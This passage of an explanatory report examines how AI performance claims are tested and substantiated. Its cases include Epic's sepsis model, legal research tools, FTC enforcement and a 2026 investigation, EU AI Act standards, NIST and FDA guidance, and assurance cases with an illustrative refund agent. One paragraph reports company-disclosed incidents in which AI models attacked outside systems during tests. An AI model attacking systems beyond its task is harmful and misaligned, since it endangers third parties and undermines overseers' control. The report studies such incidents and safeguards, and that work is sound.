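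Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, published in JAMA Internal Medicine. They studied 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, and counted only scores from before sepsis began. The model's AUC was 0.63. With an alert threshold of 6, within the range Epic recommended, the results were as follows.

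| | Patient developed sepsis | Patient didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Model gave an alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| Model gave no alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about seven in eight alerts were false. Only 183 alerts identified a patient with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time. The model was right in 80% of hospital stays, but a model that never gave an alert would have been right in 93%.

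One reason for the gap is that Wong and colleagues defined sepsis using criteria from federal health agencies, while Epic had trained its model to predict the cases that doctors had recognised. One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. Such a model can score well by producing alerts after a doctor already suspects sepsis, when they are of little use.

The AUC also depended on the time window, even for the same model at the same hospital. When the Michigan researchers tested predictions of whether sepsis would begin within the next 4 hours, instead of at any time during the stay, the AUC was 0.76, the bottom of Epic's range.

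Epic replied that the researchers had taken a hypothetical approach and left out the tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model. This is a fair objection to the counts in the table, since a hospital could choose another threshold. But another threshold wouldn't change the low AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds. Retraining the model on a hospital's own data could raise the AUC, though the result would be a different model that needs its own test.

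A later study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024), supports the concern about timing. It covered more than 77,000 Michigan hospital stays. The model's AUC was 0.87 across all its predictions but 0.62 across those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Predictions made before doctors ordered a blood culture, an early sign that they suspect an infection, were about as good as guessing.

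Epic released a revised model in 2022. According to the health news site STAT, the company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. These changes address the main criticisms. They also mean that neither Epic's old figures nor the 0.63 from Michigan applies to the revised model.

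### Legal research tools

Lawyers have submitted court documents citing cases that a chatbot invented. As a remedy, companies that sell legal databases offered language models that retrieve text from those databases. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for Lexis+ AI. Thomson Reuters told customers that it avoided hallucinations by relying on content from its Westlaw database.

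In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2025) at Stanford and Yale tested these products. They wrote 202 questions and finalized them before testing. Some were ordinary research questions, some depended on a place or date, some asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise, such as asking why a judge had dissented from a decision that the judge supported. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that didn't support it.

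In tests from spring 2024, Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately and hallucinated on 33%. A second Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, also hallucinated on 17% but gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. GPT-4 without a legal database hallucinated on 43%. With 202 questions, the margins of error are about 5 points for Lexis+ AI and 6 or 7 for Westlaw, so chance can't explain the gap between these results and a promise to avoid hallucinations.

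LexisNexis replied that it had promised reliable links, not perfect answers. Its advertisement, read literally, supports this. A link can lead to a real case even if a higher court has overruled that case, or if the case says the opposite of what the answer claims. But a lawyer who reads "100% hallucination-free" could easily expect more than a working link, and the FTC judges advertisements by how a reasonable customer would understand them.

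Thomson Reuters first objected that the initial version of the study covered only Ask Practical Law AI, which the company said was unsuitable for general legal research. The researchers had asked for access to the Westlaw tool but hadn't received it. Once Thomson Reuters gave them access, they added the tool to the study and found that it hallucinated almost twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

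Thomson Reuters also reported that its own tests had found an accuracy of about 90% on the kinds of questions its customers ask. Real customers probably ask easier questions than the researchers did, so both figures could be correct. But questions with false premises can't explain the whole difference, because even if the Westlaw tool had hallucinated on all 22 of them, its hallucination rate on the rest would still have been about 25%. Lawyers who want to use the 90% figure need to know which questions the company chose and what it counted as accurate.

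Newer tests suggest that such tools have improved, though they used different questions and products. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI compared three legal research tools and ChatGPT with lawyers on about 200 questions. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The makers of Lexis and Westlaw didn't take part, so the report doesn't show whether their tools had improved. ChatGPT came close to the specialised products, so a legal database may now add less than it did in 2024.

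Tests of the tool alone also don't account for the lawyer using it. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) gave 127 law students realistic assignments to complete with or without AI. Work done with Vincent AI, which searches a legal database, contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI. This supports a claim about supervised use, but not about answers that a firm sends out unchecked.

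### How a true figure becomes a misleading claim

A developer can usually avoid these problems by stating the test conditions in the same sentence as the figure. Workado could truthfully have advertised "98.3% accuracy on research abstracts, half of them written by ChatGPT". The omitted conditions mattered to buyers, since few marketers would have paid $49 a month for a product advertised that way.

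Critics can make the same mistake. The FTC called a detection rate an accuracy rate, and anyone who quotes the 0.63 against Epic's current model applies an old version's result to a new one. Whether a figure comes from the seller or an opponent, a buyer should check what inputs it covers, what it measures and which version produced it.

Outsiders could correct these claims only because they had relevant data or access to the product. The Norwegian students had published their results, the Michigan hospital had its own patient records, and the Stanford team eventually got access to the Westlaw tool. Hospitals using Pieces could have estimated an error rate by checking its summaries against patients' charts, but confirming a rate as low as 1 in 100,000 would have taken far more checking than a hospital is likely to do.

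### What counts as enough evidence

The Workado order defines competent and reliable evidence as tests, studies or other expert evidence that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods that their profession generally accepts as accurate. The evidence must also be sufficient in "quality, quantity, and timeliness". Medical researchers broadly agree that a claim that a drug works requires controlled trials. AI developers have no comparable agreement, and Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standard for AI performance claims is still developing.

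The order is most specific about the records Workado has to keep:

- the test plan and the reasons for choosing the methods and metrics
- the test data, where they came from and how many examples of each kind they contain
- the steps taken to keep training data out of the test
- the reasons why the test data suit the product's expected uses
- the statistical analysis, including confusion matrices, which count each kind of right and wrong answer separately

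Workado's original claim would probably have failed on the fourth item, and a confusion matrix would have shown the low detection rate on AI-written text. The order binds only Workado, but other developers can use the list to prepare for questions from the FTC or customers.

Even a developer that keeps all these records can't be sure it has enough evidence. The test data have to suit the expected uses, but the order doesn't define how closely they must match. A developer that tested its detector on blog posts might or might not have adequate support for a claim about product descriptions.

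The FTC also hasn't set a sample size. If a detector classifies 98 of 100 texts correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 93% to 99.8%. An advertiser could call this "98% accurate", and it's unclear whether the FTC would object. A larger test would narrow the range, but the order sets no maximum width.

The hardest problem for products based on language models is that providers can change a model without notice. The order's term "timeliness" suggests that evidence can become too old, but the order doesn't specify when a change to the model, its instructions or its database requires a new test. Workado needs adequate evidence every time it repeats a claim, so the safest reading is that it should retest after any change that could affect the result.

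### The FTC's 2026 proposal on accuracy

In July, the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI companies that manipulate their systems' output. President Trump had ordered such a statement in December 2025. The FTC argues that customers expect AI systems to aim for accurate and objective answers, and that a company may therefore deceive customers if it secretly steers the answers toward other goals, even if it does so to comply with a state law. Its example is Colorado's AI law, which aims to prevent discrimination.

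According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC's proposal treats hallucinations caused by technical limits as generally less concerning than deliberate steering. It also suggests that companies can reduce their legal risk by disclosing their systems' other goals prominently, instead of in the terms of service.

For claims about reliability, this distinction matters more than the dispute over state laws. A chatbot's mistakes alone wouldn't make its developer guilty of deception, but a developer that advertises a hallucination rate would need evidence for it, because customers then rely on that figure as well as on a general expectation of accuracy.

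Twenty-one attorneys general, led by the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), asked the FTC to drop the proposal. They share the FTC's concern about accuracy, but argue that AI output was never neutral, since developers shape it through their choice of data and training. In their view, adjusting a hiring tool so that it doesn't reject older applicants doesn't make it less accurate. They also argue that the FTC has no authority to override state laws through a policy statement.

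They also object to the treatment of hallucinations, because developers may eventually be able to prevent them. This is a strong objection. If a developer can halve an assistant's errors by having it check every answer twice, but skips the check to save money, the errors result partly from a design decision. The FTC attributes hallucinations to limits of technology and resources, but a developer could describe almost any cost saving as a resource limit.

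Other critics worry about government control of speech. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object to the government acting as an "arbiter of truth". R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) supports the FTC's concern about conflicting state laws but warns the agency against policing what AI systems write. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, agrees that customers should know when a system pursues goals they wouldn't expect, but thinks parts of the proposal depart from how the FTC normally analyses deception.

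### The investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers, as CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports. It had opened the investigation that summer. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed incidents in which their models attacked outside systems during tests, including Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

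The FTC sent formal demands for documents to Anthropic and OpenAI on October 14. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands and said they concern possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

The other details come from an unnamed source quoted by Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Each demand reportedly runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and for marketing materials. The source expected the FTC to compel executives to answer questions and to send demands to other AI organisations later.

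On the same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. A court has yet to decide those allegations, and an investigation isn't a finding that anyone broke the law.

If the FTC did ask for marketing materials, it may want to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. To show that a claim lacked substantiation, it would have to identify the claim, establish when the company made it, and examine the evidence the company had then. An incident in a later test could prompt that inquiry, but it wouldn't show whether the company had a reasonable basis for the claim when it made it.

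## What regulators and standards bodies ask for

The FTC judges claims after companies make them, while other public bodies set out in advance what developers should test and document. The European Union does this by law for AI systems it classes as high-risk. In the United States, NIST publishes voluntary guidance, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews test results before most AI medical devices go on sale.

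### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act became EU law in 2024. It puts most of its testing duties on providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them and sell them under their own name. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants, marking exams or deciding who gets credit. Others are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device. The phone company's assistant probably fits neither description, so its developer could ignore these rules unless a customer wrote them into a contract.

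Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, which providers can achieve through measures such as backup and fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider has to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become training data. The cybersecurity requirements cover attacks such as poisoned training data and adversarial examples.

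Article 13 covers what the provider has to tell the organisation using the system. The instructions for use must include:

- the system's intended purpose
- the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that users can expect
- known or foreseeable circumstances that could change those levels
- known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
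- where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups of people

Article 13 comes close to requiring an operating envelope. If an exam-marking system makes more mistakes on faint scans, its provider would have to warn schools. But the article doesn't require the provider to give a range for each condition, so a warning that "poor scans may reduce accuracy" might be enough.

A longer set of documents goes to the authorities. Annex IV of the Act lists its contents, which include the test procedures and data, the metrics and why they suit the system, and the test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. Providers must also describe any planned changes and how they will monitor the system in use.

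The Act sets no minimum accuracy or maximum failure rate. Under Article 9, providers must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. One company could require its exam-marking system to agree with human examiners 95% of the time and another only 85%, and both might comply if they could justify their figures. For most uses listed in Annex III, the provider assesses its own compliance, so nobody outside the company has to examine that justification before the system goes on sale.

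### Later dates and other changes

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of July 8, amended the Act before these duties applied, citing late technical standards as one reason. The rules for the uses in Annex III now apply from December 2, 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The rules for AI in regulated products apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

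The Omnibus left Articles 13 and 15 unchanged but altered some related duties. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, smaller companies may provide the Annex IV information on a simplified form. The European Commission can also limit some requirements, including those on accuracy and robustness, for products already covered by safety laws that give equal protection. It has until August 2027 to specify which ones.

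Under another change, when a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider has to tell the company about known limitations and failure modes and give it targeted access for testing. This would help a company that builds an exam marker on a general chatbot and can't see how the chatbot was tested. But the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and many providers of general chatbots may do so.

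### How a European standard works

Terms such as "appropriate level" are vague, and harmonised standards are supposed to fill in the detail. The Commission requests a standard from the European standards bodies, and committees of experts draft it. National members comment and vote on the draft in a stage called the enquiry, and normally vote again before publication. The Commission then reviews the standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, according to its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman.

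After that, anyone who follows the standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means authorities have to assume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that an annex matches each requirement to the clauses that cover it. Companies may ignore the standard, but then they have to show compliance another way.

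In May 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the AI standards, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the temporary fast track they then adopted. If a draft passes the first vote, called the enquiry, they skip the second vote and leave any comments for the next version. They could therefore publish a robustness test unchanged even after a testing laboratory pointed out that it was too easy.

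| Standard | Subject | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July and cited in the Official Journal in October |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft sent to enquiry in May, with publication forecast for January 12, 2027 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency (formerly accuracy and robustness) | In development |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | New project since August 4 |
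| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | New project since August 4 |

The letters "pr" mark a standard that isn't final. EN 18286, the only finished standard of the five, specifies how AI system providers should set up and maintain their quality management, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, reports that the standard has given a presumption of conformity since October 14. That presumption covers a provider's procedures but not the accuracy or robustness of its products.

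The cybersecurity draft is much closer to a test plan. Its table of contents, in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, includes adversarial testing, assumptions about what the attacker knows, and criteria for accepting the results. A buyer needs these details to interpret a failed attack. According to the introduction, nobody can remove every risk, and a provider may use other measures where a technique isn't reasonably attainable, as long as the provider justifies this in the technical documentation.

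Work on the standard for accuracy and robustness has almost started over. The comment period on a draft with that title closed on January 6, 2026, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), an entry in the Serbian standards catalogue. By July, the draft's number belonged to a standard on transparency, according to a list from Luxembourg, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026). In its *AI trustworthiness framework*, the German standards institute DIN lists robustness as a new project that began on August 4. DIN has a matching entry for accuracy, and neither entry lists a draft. Another DIN entry still has the old title above a summary about transparency, so a developer who orders "Accuracy and robustness" should check what the document contains.

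A robustness standard could still arrive before December 2027, but time is short. EN 18286 took about a year from the start of its enquiry, in late 2025, to its citation in the Official Journal. At that speed, a robustness draft would have to go to enquiry by about the beginning of 2027.

If standards are late, the Commission can issue its own "common specifications". The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission proposed clearer rules for using these specifications and firmer deadlines for standards. Faster work has drawn a complaint from European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho. In her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on November 27, she called for more openness about how the standards are made.

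By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It refers developers of these models to a code of practice, which can help them comply but gives no presumption of conformity.

### What Spain tells developers to do meanwhile

Spain's AI supervisory agency has published a robustness guide for providers to use until the standards arrive (AESIA, 2025). The agency advises providers to build systems that can detect when they are outside their intended conditions and can stop safely if robustness can't be assured. It also advises them to document their robustness metrics, the thresholds they use and how to interpret the results. The guide isn't binding, and following it gives no presumption of conformity.

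One of its examples is software that helps to detect false reports, such as complaints about crimes that never happened. The risk analysis finds that the worst mistake is to label a true report as false, because nobody would then deal with it properly. A few words shouldn't be enough to cause that mistake, so the provider tests small changes in wording:

1. Select equal numbers of true and false reports from the test data.
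2. Prepare a large, general list of Spanish words.
3. Make new versions of each report by randomly changing 5% of its words, using the list.

The provider can then count how often the label changes. In a report of 200 words, each new version has ten changed words.

A small company could run this test in an afternoon, and it would reveal a system that reacts to single keywords. The test is weaker evidence of how a system handles real reports, because people misspell words, leave out details and describe the same event in different ways, but they don't insert random words. A random change can also remove a "not", which might make a different label correct. A provider that wants to claim robustness to ordinary variation would also need to test paraphrases. It should report label changes separately for true and false reports, since the average could be low even with many changes of the more harmful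 kind.

AESIA warns that such results are local, meaning they hold for the tested reports and others very close to them. More tests in more places can extend the evidence, but they don't guarantee the result for every report.

Developers should also define their terms, because AESIA and NIST define reliability differently. AESIA's guide describes it as consistency between a system's first results and its later ones. For NIST, a reliable system performs as required without failure. A system that makes the same mistake every day would be reliable by AESIA's definition but not by NIST's. The guide is out of date in one respect, since it names prEN 18229-2 as the future basis for assessing accuracy and robustness. AESIA plans to revise the guide as the law and the standards change.

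### NIST's voluntary drafts

NIST published two drafts of voluntary guidance on testing in 2026. The first, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmarks, in which a program gives a language model or agent a set of tasks and scores the results. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments by March 31. The draft gives advice on choosing objectives and benchmarks, then on running the tests, and finally on analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff, but expects better reports to help buyers too.

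Researchers at Princeton University who study agent reliability told NIST that benchmark evaluations measure capability almost exclusively. NIST's draft also focuses on capability, though its introduction says that many of its practices apply to properties such as robustness. The draft treats the number of times to repeat a task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, while the researchers consider repetition essential.

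They asked NIST to make reliability a separate objective. Under the proposal, testers would add the repeated runs, changed conditions and confidence ratings that the group uses in its own tests of agents. They would report the worst outcomes as well as the average, and warn readers that a gain in accuracy isn't necessarily a gain in reliability. Most of this is easy to add to an automated test. Five runs cost about five times as much as one, which may be a lot for a long agent task but is little for a short question.

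The second draft, AI 200-2, is NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which covers AI systems of all kinds. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The framework gives organisations a four-stage method for designing an assessment around their own goals. As in a decathlon, the system goes through several "events". Together with measuring "tools", these produce data on "blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. The phone company might choose reliability as a concept and make a week of repeated requests one of its events. Comments on the draft closed on October 6.

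This flexibility suits a framework meant for everything from small statistical models to agents. But two companies could both report a "TEVV-Athlon" after testing completely different things, so a buyer would still need to read what the events were.

### What the FDA asks of medical devices

Companies need FDA authorisation before they can sell most AI software that diagnoses or treats patients. The agency's guidance isn't binding, but a company that departs from it has to persuade reviewers that its own approach is good enough. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers the whole life of a device.

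Under the draft, companies should test the device on data that are independent of the training data and represent the patients, clinics and equipment it will be used with. They should report results with confidence intervals and break them down by characteristics such as age, sex and race. If a doctor uses the output to make a decision, the company may also have to test how well the doctor and the device perform together.

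Small groups make this difficult. Suppose a test includes 60 older patients with a disease and the device detects 54 of them. Its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, is 90% in this group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 80% to 96%. With an interval that wide, the company may be unable to show that the device works as well for older patients as for younger ones.

The FDA doesn't set one pass mark for all AI devices, but targets can be set for a single product. One example is the trial of IDx-DR, software that looks for eye damage from diabetes in photographs. Abràmoff and colleagues reported in 2018 that they had set goals of 85% for sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease that the software correctly flags, and 82.5% for specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. In about 800 patients at ten US clinics, it reached 87.2% sensitivity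 and 90.7% specificity. The FDA authorised it the same year.

The estimated sensitivity met the 85% goal, but the interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial didn't rule out a true sensitivity below 85%. Anyone who sets a threshold has to say whether the estimate or the lower end of the interval must reach it, because the choice can decide whether a product passes.

Performance can also decline after approval, so the draft encourages companies to submit a monitoring plan that describes how they will collect data, notice a decline, correct it and inform users. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, which suggests that it had not settled on a method.

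A company that wants to update its device can ask for approval of the changes in advance. Congress gave the FDA this power in 2022, and the agency finalised its guidance on "predetermined change control plans" for AI in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the company intends to make
- a protocol for making and testing them, with criteria that each new version must meet
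- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the changes could affect each other

For example, a company that sells software to predict sepsis could plan to retrain it on new patient records every six months. The company might promise to release a new version only if sensitivity doesn't fall overall or drop by more than 2 percentage points in any age group. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application.

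Change plans address when a change requires new evidence, which the FTC's Workado order left open. The AI Act has a similar provision for systems that keep learning. Changes that the provider described in its original documentation don't count as a substantial modification, so they don't need a new assessment.

Both approaches work best when the company controls the changes. A device maker that relies on another company's language model would probably need a fixed version of the model, or at least advance notice of changes, before it could promise anything specific.

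### Would one test report satisfy all three?

A single report would rarely be enough, though the same test data could support several reports. For example, the report of the eye-screening trial contains the results FDA reviewers most need, which come from the intended kind of clinic and are measured against goals set beforehand.

To meet the AI Act, the company would have to add evidence of how the software handles faults and attacks, which a trial with cooperative patients and working cameras hardly tests. It would have to consider whether patients at ten US clinics resemble those in Europe, and list the foreseeable circumstances that could reduce accuracy. The software would also have to meet the EU's medical device law. If the Commission decides that this law already gives equal protection on some points, the company may have less to add.

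NIST has no power to accept or reject the report. AI 800-2 wouldn't apply, because the trial isn't an automated benchmark of a language model. The company could use the trial as one event in a TEVV-Athlon, but only if a customer wanted one.

| | AI Act | NIST drafts | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it compulsory? | Yes, for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | No | Authorisation is, for most AI devices, but the guidance isn't |
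| What does the evidence describe? | A system and its intended purpose | A model or system, as the tester chooses | A device, its patients and its users |
| Who sets the pass mark? | The provider, who must justify it | The organisation running the test | Usually the company, subject to FDA review |
| Who checks before sale? | Often only the provider | Nobody, unless a customer asks | FDA reviewers |

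A developer could follow AI 800-2 closely and produce an excellent report on a language model's answers to medical questions, but the FDA and EU authorities would still ask about the finished product, including its instructions, its software and the people who use it.

### Fixed thresholds or required processes

All three bodies leave most of the numbers for others to set, and people disagree about whether they should. With a fixed threshold and test, a school could compare two exam-marking systems directly, and an authority could prove a violation by running the test. The Princeton researchers suggest that AI could have reliability targets similar to those that aircraft systems have to meet, which depend on how serious a failure would be.

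Engineers set numerical reliability targets for aircraft systems as a whole, but DO-178C, the usual standard for aircraft software, sets no failure rate for the software. It requires stricter development and checking where a failure would do more harm. Regulators have little choice, because nobody can run enough tests to show a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. A numerical threshold is much more practical for an assistant that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 requests, since about 3,000 suitable tests can be enough.

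A badly chosen threshold can favor the worse product. If the law had required sepsis software to be right in 90% of hospital stays, Epic's model would have failed in Michigan, while a model that never gave an alert would have passed. A legal minimum would therefore have to cover several measures, and the right balance between missed cases and false alarms depends on the use.

Robustness is even harder to reduce to one number. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that it depends on which aspect of performance should stay stable, which changes the system has to withstand, and where it will operate. A tester has to decide these things first. The paper proposes layered standards, so that general rules can lead to tests for particular contexts.

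Process requirements avoid this problem, because a company can follow the same procedure for an exam marker and a lift. They are also easy to satisfy on paper. Suppose the provider of the false-report detector runs AESIA's word-change test before every release, accepts any version that gives altered reports the same label in at least 80% of cases, and files signed test results each time. Its paperwork may be complete even though one altered report in five gets a different label. To object, an authority would have to argue that 80% isn't "appropriate", which is much harder than showing that the provider missed a legal minimum.

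The AI Act reduces this weakness by making providers declare their accuracy. A provider that declares 95% agreement with human examiners can't easily defend a system that achieves 85% in the same conditions. A declared level of robustness means much less until there is a common way to measure it. A standard test would be useful even without a pass mark, because buyers could compare results and authorities could see which providers had set unusually low targets.

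Minimum scores could be set for individual uses once enough comparable results exist, as the eye-screening trial had performance goals for one disease and one kind of patient. The new European accuracy standard is unlikely to supply them because its scope is "not specific to any particular sector", according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. A minimum score for exam marking would therefore have to come from education authorities or from the schools that buy the software.

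## Assembling the evidence into an argument

A developer that has done everything regulators ask has test reports, attack logs and usage records, each relevant to a different question. An assurance case is a structured written argument in which the developer links a claim to this evidence and states the assumptions and doubts. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces safety cases to industrial disasters in Britain, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. In response, investigators recommended that operators argue explicitly that their plants were safe. The practice has since spread to railways, cars, aircraft, medical devices and weapons.

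### The parts of an assurance case

The most common way to draw a safety case is goal structuring notation (GSN), which has four main parts:

- A goal is a claim, such as "the pump is safe".
- A strategy explains how several smaller goals together support a larger one.
- A solution refers to the evidence for a goal.
- Context defines the terms and states the assumptions.

Hawkins uses the example of an insulin pump. The top goal is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use". The context specifies which pump, which uses are routine, and that "adequately safe" means the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. The strategy is to deal with the known hazards one at a time, so low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection each have a smaller goal. The developer keeps dividing goals until evidence can support each one directly.

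A good case also lists its defeaters, the doubts that would undermine a claim or its link to the evidence. The strategy in the pump's case, for example, relies on a list of hazards, so the argument fails if the list is incomplete.

Richard and colleagues think the link between evidence and claim is the weakest part of an argument about an AI agent, because the agent can change after testers have examined it.

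### An illustration: an agent that pays refunds

Suppose an online clothes shop wants an AI agent to handle refunds. This example is an illustration, and all its figures are invented. The developer would like to claim that the agent is reliable, and defines this as follows:

- **Permitted operations:** The agent may read the logged-in customer's orders and the returns policy, refund up to €200 per order to the card that paid, and pass up to 15% of requests to staff.
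- **Severe failure:** The shop pays a refund that its policy doesn't allow, or pays the wrong amount.
- **Minor failure:** The agent refuses a refund that is due.
- **Target rate:** At most 1 request in 1,000 ends in a severe failure and at most 20 in a minor one.

A language model proposes each refund, and a second copy of the same model checks the proposal against the policy. A small ordinary program then enforces the €200 limit and makes the payment. The developer divides its claim about severe failures into seven smaller claims and attaches one piece of evidence to each.

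| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's requests fit the tested conditions | Documentation: 85% of last year's requests were in English and concerned one order of up to €200. Staff handle the rest. | New products may bring new kinds of request. |
| No order is refunded more than €200 | Proof: it covers every possible sequence of instructions to the payment program. | The database may list one order twice. |
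| Severe failures are rare | Statistical test: the agent proposed 20 wrong refunds in 2,000 past requests. The checker missed 50 of 1,000 wrong refunds that testers had made up. | The checker may miss more of the agent's own mistakes. |
| Faults add few failures | Stress test: out-of-date order records caused wrong refunds in 30 of 500 tasks. | Nobody has measured how often records are out of date. |
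| Fraud gains little | Attack: three specialists who could read the agent's instructions obtained two undeserved refunds in 100 hours. | Fraudsters can share a method that works. |
| Real use resembles the tests | Records from use: staff found no severe failure in a pilot with 400 requests. | A system that fails 4 times in 1,000 has a 20% chance of this result. |
| The developer counted correctly | Outside test: another firm regraded 200 results and agreed on 198. | The developer chose which results to send. |

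The argument is weakest in the third row. The agent proposes a wrong refund in 1% of requests, and the checker misses 5% of wrong refunds. The developer multiplies these figures and gets 0.05%, or 0.5 severe failures in 1,000, which is half the permitted rate.

### When failure rates may be multiplied

A wrong refund gets through only if the agent makes a mistake and the checker then misses it. The chance of this is

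P(agent wrong) × P(checker misses it, given that the agent is wrong).

The developer used the checker's miss rate on made-up mistakes for the second factor. This is correct only if the checker catches the agent's real mistakes as often as the made-up ones. But the agent and the checker are copies of one model, so if the agent misapplies a policy clause, the checker will probably misapply it too and miss the mistake.

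The developer tests the checker on the 20 wrong refunds that the agent actually proposed. The checker approves eight, a miss rate of 40% instead of 5%. The whole system would therefore have made 8 severe failures in 2,000 requests, or 4 in 1,000. Twenty mistakes are too few to measure the miss rate precisely, but even the low end of the 95% confidence interval, 19%, would give about 1.9 severe failures in 1,000.

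Redundancy works better for machine parts that wear out at random than for software, because two pumps seldom break at the same moment. Khlaaf points out that software failures are systematic, meaning they have a cause in the design and recur under the same conditions. A second copy of a program has the same design, so those conditions would make it fail too.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how often two agents fail together. In each task, one agent passed its work to another, and an ordinary program checked whether each had followed its rules. The researchers ran 6,000 tasks with two copies of the same Mistral model and 6,000 with models from different companies.

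| | Two copies of one model | Models from different companies |
|---|---|---|
| First agent fails | 39.4% | 37.9% |
| Second agent fails | 37.2% | 36.9% |
| Both fail, if independent | 14.6% | 14.0% |
| Both fail, as measured | 36.3% | 33.1% |

The two agents failed together about two and a half times as often as multiplying their separate failure rates predicts, and using a different model helped only a little. Part of the excess may have occurred because the second agent received bad work from the first. But when agents worked separately in another of the team's experiments, two copies of one model still both failed in 83% of the tasks in which at least one failed. Replacing one copy with another company's model lowered this to about 64%.

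When every agent in a chain has to succeed, multiplying their success rates usually underestimates the chain's reliability. The two copies succeeded in 60.6% and 62.9% of tasks, so both would have succeeded in 38% if their results were independent. In fact, both succeeded in 60%, because they mostly failed on the same tasks. Such shared failures are also why multiplying the failure rates of an agent and its checker usually overestimates reliability.

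A better model makes fewer mistakes, but its copies can still share most of them. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) tested how well models work out what their teammates are doing in cooperative tasks. GPT-5.4-mini misread a teammate 32% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 only 11%. The chance that three copies all misread the same teammate was 16% for GPT-5.4-mini and 9% for Claude Opus 5.5. If the copies' mistakes were independent, those figures would have been 3.4% and 0.15%.

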